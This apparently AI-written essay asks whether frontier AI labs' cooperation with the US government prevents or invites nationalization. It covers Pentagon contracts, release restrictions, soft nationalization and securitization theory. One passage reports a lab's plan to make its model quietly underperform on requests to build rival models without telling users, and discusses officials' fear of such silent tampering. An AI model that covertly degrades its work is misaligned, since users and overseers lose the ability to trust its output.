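# Does AI Labs' Cooperation with the State Prevent Nationalization or Bring It Closer?

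## What nationalization means here, and how the labs have worked with the state

Nationalization is the transfer of a company, or of its assets, from private owners to the state. The United States has done this rarely, and mostly in emergencies. In 2009 the Treasury took about 61 percent of General Motors to get the company through bankruptcy, and by the end of 2013 it had sold every share. Since 2024 people have debated whether Washington might do something similar to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The idea began in speculative essays and now appears in a company filing. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, made public in October 2026, lists possible nationalization among the company's political risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

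The same labs have meanwhile moved closer to the government. They have sold models to the military, let government testers examine models before release, and described advanced AI as a matter of national security. Some observers think a state that already gets what it wants from private companies has no reason to take them over. Others think each act of cooperation makes state control more normal and the next step easier, while international and civilian alternatives weaken. They disagree partly because "control" can mean several different things.

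### Four things a state can hold

A state can own all or part of a lab. It can control use, meaning what a deployed model may do for a given customer. It can hold release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. It can also have access to information about what the labs are training and the results of their safety tests. Formal seizure is the most extreme form of state control. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, argues in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, summer 2026) that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, because the issue is who holds these decision rights.

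In practice, the four don't always occur together. Ownership, for example, doesn't always give a government a say in how a company is run. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, on terms that gave it no board seat and no right to inside information. A minority stake like this falls well short of nationalization.

The government can gain control over how a model is used without owning shares in the lab. It usually does this through an "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets it use the model for anything the law permits, even if the lab's own usage policy forbids it. A lab that signs one keeps its owners, release schedule and research secrets, but gives up the right to prohibit particular lawful missions. Anthropic refused such terms in early 2026 for that reason.

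In June 2026, the government exercised release authority over Anthropic's model Fable 5 by restricting access to it, though it neither owned any of the company nor controlled how the military could use its models. Fortune (2026) reported that while Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington arguing against the restriction, the Department of War (the Pentagon's name since September 2025) was announcing that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. The department, a different arm of the state from the one restricting access, had clashed with Anthropic over military use and failed to get the terms it wanted.

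Access to information is the lightest of the four. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results, but gave officials no say over what the companies then did. The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense.

If the other three are available separately, ownership mainly adds residual control rights, the right to decide in situations that a contract does not cover. A contract or an export order deals with what its drafters foresaw, and the owner decides the rest. Since nobody can list in advance what the technology will be able to do next, the owner may have a lot left to decide. Still, strong control can come close to ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the DPA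 lets the executive compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. Read literally, it might let a president cut off computing power to every private training run and so force all frontier work into one government project. The result could be much the same as ownership, even though no shares would change hands. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without backing from Congress or the courts.

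### Degrees of state involvement

Triolo's essay in the Cairo Review describes four stages of state involvement. The first is visibility, which includes mandatory reporting, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters, incident reports and security requirements. The second is conditional permission, in which the state sets conditions on certain deployments, limits who may use a model, restricts the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and has a say over dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. The third is operational integration, in which labs run classified development streams, defense and intelligence agencies depend on their products, and the government directs some of the labs' capacity while giving them priority for chips and power. The fourth is ownership, which Triolo thinks becomes a serious option only if the earlier stages fail to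 meet the government's expectations, or after a crisis.

This order works well as a scale of how far the state reaches into a company, but it fits the American timeline poorly. Anthropic's models entered secure government environments, a third-stage event, in November 2024, a year and a half before the restriction on Fable 5, a second-stage event. The state's visibility into the labs also shrank for a while after President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order in January 2025, leaving only testing that the labs had agreed to. A later stage can therefore arrive before an earlier one, and an earlier one can lapse while a later one grows. Anyone who argues that one step leads to the next has to show how.

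Everything on the scale short of ownership can add up to soft nationalization, which means growing state control over privately owned labs through contracts, rules, orders and pressure. AI governance researchers proposed the term in August 2024 to counter a prediction that Washington would gather the leading labs into a new Manhattan Project. They argued that a full takeover would destroy shareholder value, invite years of litigation and remove the private competition that American officials credit for their country's lead. A mix of lighter tools would satisfy nearly every security aim the government has, leaving ownership as a last resort. For example, the government could post permanent officials inside a lab, demand seats on its board, require approval for large training runs, vet customers or keep a register of chips.

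The weak point in that reasoning is its reliance on ordinary politics. Officials who see AI as an important industry care a lot about lawsuits and share prices, but they would care much less if they believed that a single company was about to determine the balance of power between states. A defender of the concept can answer that even then the government would want particular kinds of control, such as over cyber operations or weapons work, and would gain little from also owning a chatbot business. Which view is right depends on how large those residual rights turn out to be.

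China offers a comparison because its government starts with far stronger tools. Triolo lists security reviews, model registration, procurement, allocation of computing power and party channels inside firms, and concludes that these tools give Beijing less need to seize a lab outright. Beijing also has a reason to hold back, since a nationalized lab might lose its best researchers and fall behind. This is an analyst's judgment about intentions, and it might not hold in wartime. Still, China is one large case in which extensive state control has so far coexisted with private ownership.

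### How the labs have accommodated the state

Accommodation means the steps a lab takes to meet the state's security wishes. Contracts are the most visible form. Another is early access, which lets government evaluators examine a model before its public release. Labs and agencies also share people. A former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, sits on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, according to the Cairo Review. Some labs have also changed their rules on how customers may use their models.

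The last form of cooperation is framing AI publicly in ways that support the state. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies promoted the idea of a contest with China. It opens with a full-page newspaper advertisement from just after the January 2025 inauguration, in which Scale AI's chief executive told the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale AI supplies training data and is not a frontier lab, but the heads of frontier labs have made related arguments. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that democracies should keep an advantage over authoritarian rivals in advanced AI.

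Accommodation has to be something the lab could have declined, so complying with a binding order does not count. That distinction has become less clear. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day channel for showing new models to the government before release, but Triolo cites reports that several AI executives now believe they are expected to give early access, whether or not any rule requires it.

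The table gives the main steps. Rock-Torcivia (2025), in *OpenAI given $200 million contract with Department of Defense*, covers several of these steps between August 2024 and June 2025. The official sources for the Pentagon awards are the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) for the OpenAI contract and an announcement by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), for the group of four a month later. Fortune (2026) covered the February 2026 agreement.

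| Date | Step | Form |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy | Changed usage rules |
| June 2024 | OpenAI appoints Paul Nakasone, former NSA director, to its board | Shared staff |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Early access |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, brings Claude into secure government environments | Contract, classified work |
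| January 2025 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Gov for public agencies | Product for the state |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Changed usage rules |
| June 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude Gov for national security customers | Product for the state |
| June 16, 2025 | OpenAI wins a Pentagon prototype agreement valued at $200 million | Contract |
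| July 14, 2025 | The Pentagon announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling | Contract |
| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI and the Pentagon announce an agreement on the use of its models | Contract |
| By mid-2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI join OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary government testing | Early access |

The labs attached reservations to several of these steps. When OpenAI took the June 2025 award, one of its officials told Breaking Defense that its policies still barred using its models to develop or use weapons (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025). In February 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was willing to let the company build its own "safety stack", a layered system of safeguards. Anthropic did extensive classified work while refusing to support mass surveillance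 of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The labs therefore cannot be divided clearly into those that cooperate and those that refuse, since Anthropic ended up in open conflict with the Pentagon but appears in the table about as often as its rivals.

### What the contracts are worth

OpenAI's $200 million government contract seems too small to have tied the company to the state. Breaking Defense calculated at the time that it equaled 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed. The $200 million was also a ceiling, and the government had legally committed only $1,999,998 when it signed, according to the U.S. Department of War notice.

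Little money seems to have followed. Breaking Defense had taken the planned finish date of July 2026 as a good sign, since many large Pentagon technology contracts spread their headline value over years and guarantee only a fraction of it. But HigherGov's federal contract entry *HQ08832590012*, last modified in March 2026, still shows only about $2.0 million committed in total, with the end date pushed back to June 2027. According to the audited figures reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, or roughly $2 million every 80 minutes. The agreement shows that a contract's headline value can far exceed the money committed, but the labs' total government business may be larger than this one record suggests, because other money may reach them through cloud companies, resellers or classified budgets.

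*Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes the awards as two-year contracts. If the Pentagon had paid each one in full, which is a generous assumption, each lab would have received $100 million a year. The next table compares that with the labs' run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a year). The figures up to August 2025 and for the end of that year come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The later ones come from *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) and, for OpenAI, from *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

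| Lab and date | Run rate | $100 million a year as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, start of 2025 | $1 billion | 10% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.12% |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $13 billion | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | about $70 billion | 0.14% |

A fully paid award would have been a significant sum for Anthropic in early 2025, but by late 2026 it would have been negligible for either company. The Pentagon had moved most of its work away from Anthropic by June 2026, yet the company's run rate still rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October.

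The wider funding of AI is just as lopsided. The Council on Foreign Relations puts private US investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. The comparison leaves out military research, but it still contrasts clearly with the Manhattan Project, which the state paid for from the start.

So contract revenue is a poor explanation of why the labs accommodate the government, and a poor measure of the government's hold on them. The government has stronger levers. Labs need official goodwill to get chips, power, building permits and access to foreign markets, as Triolo notes in the Cairo Review. An official finding against a lab can also worry its private customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to Nolan, that its fight with the Pentagon could lead buyers to delay purchases or demand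 extra protections in their contracts. The government also depends on the labs. In June 2026 the Department of War said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", an admission that it had relied heavily on one.

### A question of cause

Between 2024 and 2026 the labs did more for the state, and the state took more control over the labs. No frontier lab passed into public ownership, although by June 2026 President Trump had voiced interest in public stakes in them. Those who think cooperation protects the labs can point to the absence of any takeover, while their opponents can point to the state's increased control as a sign that cooperation invites it.

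The record could also look the same if cooperation had made no difference. Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved as AI grows important to armies and economies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, they write that they have seen no credible story in which the present light-touch arrangement stays stable. If they are right, more capable models would produce both trends, because the military would want the models, the labs would sell them, and officials would worry about who else might get them. Causation may also run the other way, with labs offering access because they expect pressure and hope to shape it.

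The question is therefore whether the state would have taken more or less control if the labs had cooperated less. The answer may differ across the four things a state can hold. Giving officials early access to models might well make them less interested in ownership, while also creating the offices and habits that later let them block a release. We cannot observe how the state would have treated less cooperative labs in 2024, so the closest evidence comes from cases where labs facing the same government at the same time behaved differently, and cases where the state acted against a lab that had already given it most of what it asked for.

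## The case that cooperation prevents a takeover

People who think cooperation protects the labs start from what the state needs. An army or an intelligence agency needs capable models that run inside its own systems and do what it asks, and it can buy those. Taking over the company as well would mean paying an enormous price for something it already has. In steps, the argument is:

1. The state wants assured use of the best models for national security, and cares about ownership only as a way to get it.
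2. A willing lab can provide that use by contract, and lighter tools such as security rules and early testing can cover most of what contracts leave out.
3. A takeover would cost a great deal in litigation, money, staff and lost time, and might ruin the lab.
4. A government does not pay a high price for what it already gets at a low one.

Therefore a state that the labs serve well has no reason to seize them.

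No single person has defended every step of this argument. Policy researchers, two chief executives and a newsletter writer have each supplied parts of it, but they disagree about how likely a takeover is and whether it would be bad.

### What the state wants from a lab

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 gives some support to the idea that the state wants to use AI labs' models rather than own the labs. In March a source told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the defense secretary's bottom line was "all lawful uses". Some other officials wanted Anthropic's models for combat and cyber defense, and gave the company much of the credit for an American lead of six to twelve months over China in applying AI to defense. The dispute was about terms of use, and nobody in that account was asking for shares in the company. When the talks failed, the Pentagon replaced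 Anthropic with OpenAI, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*.

That is how a customer behaves, and it suggests that a capable rival willing to do the work may protect a lab from seizure more than the lab's own good conduct does. A government with three or four frontier suppliers can drop one. If a single lab pulled far ahead of the rest, the state would have no comparable supplier to turn to, and that lab's refusal would matter much more.

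But the military is only one part of the state, and a state can want more than the use of AI. The researchers who coined the term "soft nationalization" see ownership as a last resort, and they wrote scenarios to illustrate their view. In one, set in late 2029, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. Washington responds by requiring security clearances for key researchers, government seats on lab boards and permits for advanced chips, but the labs stay private. In another, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. The government buys all the company's shares, takes over its staff and bans similar research elsewhere.

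In the weapons scenario the government wants more of a capability, but in the virus scenario it wants to keep the model from everyone else, which a supply contract does not do. Licenses and export orders might, so even the virus scenario does not clearly require government ownership. But a lab could serve the Pentagon perfectly and still alarm officials who worry about what its other customers are doing.

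### What a seizure would cost

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, gives the fullest account of the difficulties. Jhallard concedes that if the stakes are high enough, a government can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers. The law would still slow the government down. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act mostly to steer physical goods such as steel, aluminum and medical supplies. A lab ordered to supply a model that never refuses requests can reply that it has no such product. Officials would struggle to specify one, because nobody fully understands how training a model to behave well relates to training it to be capable. Courts have also stopped presidents. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during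 the Korean War.

Nationalization would also be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. General Motors was bankrupt when the Treasury acquired its stake, whereas Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) refers to AI companies with trillion-dollar valuations. At that price, buying one lab would cost about as much as the United States spends on its military in a year, and the owners might well sue for more.

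Running the lab would cost even more. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, told the talk show TBPN in March 2026 that government contracts run to single-digit billions of dollars, while capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. He thinks only companies that sell to everyone can sustain that spending. He compared the situation to the early years of the chipmaker Intel, whose co-founder Bob Noyce chose to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because its orders were guaranteed but small. A state-owned lab could keep selling to commercial customers, as General Motors did under government ownership. But foreign companies and governments would have a new reason to buy elsewhere, and the Treasury would have to cover any shortfall.

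Unwritten knowledge is the hardest part of a frontier lab for a state to seize. According to jhallard, the staff cannot always explain why a training run succeeds or fails, and a handful of specialists determine whether a lab leads. Meta hired star researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but it still had not caught up when jhallard's essay appeared.

These people can also leave. Non-compete agreements do not bind them in California, and many of the most senior are rich enough to give up their shares. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to classify drone images, is a precedent for staff resistance. Google withdrew from it after employees objected, as Thompson and his hosts recalled, though the company later returned to military work. Officials seem aware of the problem. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms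 in February 2026, some officials suspected him of appealing to engineers at rival companies and feared this would sour future dealings with the industry, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

Losing people slows a lab down, and a lab that slows down soon stops being a frontier lab. The essay by jhallard describes how this might happen in a hypothetical case. The government orders a lab to retrain a model without its refusals, and the lab complies but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people resign over a month, probably starting with senior safety researchers, and the reorganization distracts everyone else. Investors lower the company's valuation. Because the company owes huge sums for computing power, the government steps in with loan guarantees and demands board seats in return. Classified work then divides the staff into those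 with clearances and those without. Customers switch to better models, so the lab loses the usage data it needs to improve, and the state ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

Events in the rest of 2026 partly test this account. According to jhallard, the threat of intervention alone would start to cut off a lab's funding. Anthropic received a supply-chain-risk designation, a government finding that a supplier endangers security, which shuts it out of certain government work. It then faced the June restriction on Fable 5. Yet its revenue kept growing fast that year, and it still prepared a stock market listing. Nobody forced it to retrain a model or took its shares, so the harsher half of the sequence remains untested. Still, labs seem to withstand pressure better than the essay suggests, so the state can push them harder without ruining them.

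The risk of losing researchers may also deter the government less over time. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research, and in June 2026 Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* described models as increasingly useful in creating their successors. jhallard argues that government pressure would break a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, but that a lab that depends on 15 executives and automated research looks more like a defense contractor, which the government has decades of practice handling. The government could wait until the labs need fewer researchers. If so, the labs' best protection against seizure is temporary, and cooperation would have to keep preventing a takeover without it.

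### Why a willing lab is worth more

Even if seizing a lab were easy, the state would still need its staff to do good work. A copied model would, jhallard estimates, fall behind the best commercial systems within a quarter, and within a year it might trail what skilled hobbyists can run at home. The state therefore needs a steady supply of new models, and people willing to fix them when they refuse a task or fail in use. It can replace a lab's chief executive but can't force researchers to work 80-hour weeks or volunteer good ideas.

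Officials would also struggle to notice what they were not getting. They can read benchmark scores and audit reports, but they cannot easily see how quickly a research team is learning. An episode from June 2026 shows how much a lab could hide. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would make the model perform worse on requests to develop rival frontier models, without telling users when this happened. The company soon backed down and openly routed such requests to an older model instead. Although the policy concerned competitors and Anthropic had disclosed it in advance, Stratechery took it as evidence that the company was able and willing to alter its models silently to suit its own preferences.

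A supplier that wants the mission to succeed has no reason to tamper with its models, which is a good argument for partnership. But the risk of tampering is also an argument for ownership, because officials who cannot check what a supplier has done to a model may decide that they need to own the supplier. Leaving the labs in private hands requires more trust than a signed contract provides.

Partnership could also drive staff away, since some of the researchers who would leave a seized lab would also leave one that served the military too eagerly. Thompson told TBPN that OpenAI's stance matched the views of the wider public but was far from those of the San Francisco engineers the company needs to hire.

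### Motive, pretext and terms

"Cooperation protects the labs" can mean that it removes the state's motive for a takeover, that it removes the pretext, or only that it gets the labs better terms. The numbered argument above is about motive. It fails if the government wants something the labs can't provide by serving the military, such as keeping a model from foreigners or giving the public a share of AI profits.

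Alex Karp warns mostly against giving politicians a pretext for nationalization. He runs Palantir, a data software company that sells to military and intelligence agencies and builds on the labs' models. *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) describes his remarks at an industry summit in early March 2026, where he said technology companies would bring nationalization on themselves if they took away white-collar jobs and also turned on the military. He feared a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right agree on nothing except taking over the industry. The workers he meant were highly educated and mostly Democratic, so a lab that eliminated their jobs while fighting the Pentagon could end up without allies in either party. On this account, serving the military protects a lab politically, even if the lab doesn't satisfy every official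 wish, as long as politicians have no excuse to take it over.

Karp spoke of a danger to "our industry", so if he is right, one lab's refusal could lead the state to take over all of them, including those that cooperate. Cooperation also addresses only half of the problem, since the job losses would continue whether or not the labs served the military.

Karp's later statements increasingly emphasized the other half. In June he said executives who boast about AI layoffs might as well sign up to Senator Bernie Sanders's program, according to *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts* (Fore, 2026). That month he also predicted full nationalization, saying that within two years people would ask why Sanders had wanted only 50 percent public ownership. The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* reports that he had been warning AI executives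 privately for six months. By September he was talking about legal liability. As described in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* (Novak, 2026), he seemed to believe that the labs wanted the government to cap what they would owe when their models cause harm, and that only nationalization could achieve this.

So in six months Karp went from warning the labs about a nationalization they could avoid to predicting one that was apparently inevitable. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to Pentagon contracts on the government's terms by the end of February. If refusing the military were the main cause of nationalization, their agreement should have made it less likely. Karp could answer that Anthropic's continued refusal was enough to bring nationalization on the whole industry. But his case now seems to rest mostly on jobs and liability,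 and a defense contract does little about either.

Sam Altman's position best fits the modest claim about terms. In March 2026 he said he thought nationalization was unlikely on the current path, and that a close partnership between governments and the labs was important. He also said it might be better if a government project built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By contrast, most others who recommend cooperation treat a takeover as the harm to avoid.

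He gave a democratic reason for deferring to the state. According to Semafor, he wrote that he was terrified of AI companies acting as though they had more power than the government. He still pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, saying the Constitution forbids it. A lab on good terms with the government may be able to keep such a limit, where a hostile lab would lose the contract. This version of the case is the easiest to defend but is also the most limited, because state control may still grow a great deal, with cooperative labs only having more say in how.

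### A private veto over a decisive capability

Thompson also advises cooperation, but his argument is harsher. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in March 2026, starts from the claim that law ultimately depends on someone with the power to enforce it. Some capabilities change what a state is free to do. The United States can bomb Iran, for example, but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if AI becomes that powerful, a company that decides how the military may use it is building a rival center of power, which no government will tolerate. Either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and lets Congress and the president set the limits, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

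Readers interpreted this argument in opposite ways. The journalist Nilay Patel called it a case for fascism, while Gruber (2026) saw a case against corporate rule and complained that Congress was absent from the affair. Thompson told TBPN that he had meant to describe how states behave, not endorse it. He shares Anthropic's worry about surveillance but would have liked the company to sell to the government while Congress passed a law to address it.

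In the essay, a lab that disobeys the state faces ruin or a change of management, neither of which requires public ownership. The essay is therefore better evidence that defiance is dangerous than that obedience prevents nationalization.

A bigger difficulty is that, by Thompson's reasoning, the labs may have no safe course. If AI is a decisive source of power, a friendly lab holds that power just as a hostile one does, and its managers might change their minds or be replaced. Thompson wrote in June that conflict between Anthropic and the government had been inevitable, because if the current model was not powerful enough to justify drastic action, a later one would be. The same could be true of OpenAI's next model.

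Thompson could reply that he only calls a lab intolerable if it openly asserts its independence, and a lab that has given up its veto no longer does so. But officials would have to believe the lab had given it up, and Altman's pledge on surveillance suggests that even a deferential lab keeps part of its veto. To verify that a lab had given up its veto, the government would want inspectors, staff with clearances, or a say in who runs the company. On these premises, cooperation might well keep a lab in private hands, but only by giving the state much of an owner's control.

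### Advice from interested parties

Karp has obvious reasons to want compliant labs. Palantir's main AI platform runs on frontier models, including Claude, and Gioino points out that losing Claude for military work could force the company to rebuild its product in the middle of contracts. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a manifesto by Karp and a coauthor that urges American technology companies to build AI weapons and not give in to protesters. In a July interview with CNBC, Karp attacked the government's relationship with the leading AI firms and called the industry's prices a "wealth tax" on businesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview* (2026). Altman had an interest too, since OpenAI had just taken over military work that Anthropic was losing.

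The advice may still be right. Karp says he has been heavily involved in decisions about where the military can deploy such models, and he may know more than most people about what officials will tolerate. Altman's remark about a government project runs against OpenAI's commercial interest, which makes it harder to dismiss, though he risked little by making it if he thought such a project unlikely. Thompson's argument does not depend on a military contract, but he acknowledges a bias from having lived in Taiwan for nearly two decades and says he distrusts Amodei's judgment on national security. The drawbacks of a seizure support the case more firmly than any of these opinions, because they rest largely on facts about pay, funding and law that outsiders can check.

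### When the threat does the work

Gizmodo summarized Karp's warning more bluntly, as a choice between doing what the Trump administration asks and being ready for nationalization. Futurism took the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a sign that the government had begun taking what it wants from technology companies instead of asking for it. If the labs comply because they fear seizure, the government doesn't have to seize anything. An observer would see loyal labs and no takeover, and might credit cooperation with restraining the state even though the state had already got what it wanted.

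Defenders of cooperation can answer that governments often pressure companies. Sharp and Thompson note in Stratechery's weekly round-up that the American government has long done so, and that companies have often challenged it in court. A lab that gives in keeps its owners and other customers, and it can refuse the next contract. A later government can also drop a contract term far more easily than it can return a company to private hands. Altman said that the government had not threatened OpenAI to get its deal.

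But he also called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor. Once one lab has been publicly punished for refusing, the government has less need to threaten the others. In the New York Times interview *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House sensibly separated the Pentagon's rejection of a supplier's limits on use, which he thought perfectly reasonable, from the punishment, which he saw as the real question. If refusing would lose a lab only the contract, labs that cooperate have made a choice, but if refusing risks the company itself, the government already has some of the control that cooperation was meant to prevent.

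## The case that cooperation brings state control closer

Critics think cooperation makes the state want more from the labs and makes a takeover easier, whereas people who argue that cooperation protects the labs assume that neither changes. A military that relies on a model wants more from its maker than an occasional customer would, and a government whose own staff understand the model can intervene more easily.

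The case is strongest when divided into four mechanisms. Lab leaders who compare AI to weapons make exceptional measures easier to accept. A military that depends on a model will demand guaranteed access to it. Cleared staff, classified systems and testing offices make later control easier. Officials come to expect every lab to offer what one lab volunteers. Each mechanism could operate without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

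### Framing AI as a weapon

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone successfully presents it as one, a process they called securitization. They built on the idea of a speech act, which means doing something by saying it, such as making a promise. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the example of people who called a migrant camp in Calais "the Jungle", which also presented it as lawless and dangerous.

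Securitization starts when a speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that something urgently threatens the survival of a thing worth protecting and that normal procedures can't deal with the threat. The theory calls the thing to be protected the referent object, which may be a state, a way of life or humanity as a whole. The attempt succeeds if the relevant audience, such as legislators, officials or voters, accepts the claim. The government can then justify measures that people would otherwise reject, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes a description of this shift as moving politics "beyond the established rules of the game".

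The theory takes no position on whether the threat is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that success means only that the portrayal persuaded people. An early attempt with AI seems to have failed because it did not persuade its audience. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

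Paul Triolo, writing in the Cairo Review, argues that lab leaders have themselves argued for exceptional state authority. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have all cited catastrophic risk as a reason to govern AI. In Triolo's view, Dario Amodei goes further by linking that risk to competition with China. Triolo thinks this conflates two claims: that advanced AI needs strong safety rules, and that the United States and its labs should keep a decisive lead. Anyone who accepts both will see AI much as governments see arms, and governments don't let manufacturers make the big decisions about arms.

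Triolo's best example is Anthropic's restricted release of its model Mythos. Because Mythos was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic kept it from the general public and gave it only to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software. He argues that Anthropic thereby accepted the main premise behind state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

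A model can be too dangerous for an ordinary launch even if security officials are the wrong people to decide when to launch it. Drug companies, for example, need approval before they sell a new medicine, but they get it from a civilian regulator that follows published rules. The argument for exceptional state authority therefore also depends on the premise that ordinary regulation would be too slow or too weak.

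Talk of a race with China supplies that premise. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) examined the risks of such talk and explored other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it distorts reality and could become self-fulfilling. If Washington treats AI as a strategic weapon, Beijing may conclude that American labs are part of a military project and draw its own labs closer to the state. Washington would then take this as proof that it was right.

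Decent evidence supports the first half of his argument. According to a Transformer article based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh coauthored, China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, and a government's published plans may leave out its most sensitive ones. The word "fiction" therefore fits the supposed state-led sprint better than it fits the competition between companies.

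The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote in 2025 that this framing brings the labs government support, lets them present calls for accountability as harmful to the nation, and helps make them "too strategically important" to fail. OpenAI even argued that letting AI companies train on copyrighted material was a security imperative. The institute expected the Trump administration to want the industry to act more in line with the state's interests in return, though officials left the details vague. A company that asks for favors because it is vital to national security has little ground to object when officials treat it that way.

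Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) similarly argues that if executives are right that their products will destroy livelihoods on a huge scale, they can't complain that partial nationalization is unfair.

Comparisons with nuclear weapons also shape the remedies people propose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states would deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack critical AI infrastructure. A private company would have an odd place in such a standoff. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, rejects the comparison, saying that he recommends his chips to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. Huang has an obvious interest in avoiding chip controls, but Triolo shares his worry that the wrong analogy could push both governments toward treating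 AI as a weapon.

### Where the theory fits badly

The theory predicts that a successful security claim leads to exceptional measures, but not that those measures will restrict the company that made the claim. American AI companies have often used the China threat to get fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates a nearly irresistible argument against regulation. It quotes Amazon telling the White House that open markets and "technological dynamism" best serve the country's security. Up to 2025, the framing seems to have protected the industry at least as much as it exposed it to state control.

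Speakers also disagree about what needs protecting. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press, and coded passages by theme. Most of the technical texts presented AI as a danger to humanity, which points toward international agreements. Government texts focused more on the nation, but they varied widely. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, military themes made up 10.67 percent of the coded passages and regulation 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, military themes made up 1.60 percent and regulation 20.32 percent. The sample is small and the researchers chose the texts, so the results can't show how Washington as a whole thinks, but they do show that officials can take AI seriously as a danger without adopting the language of enemies and war.

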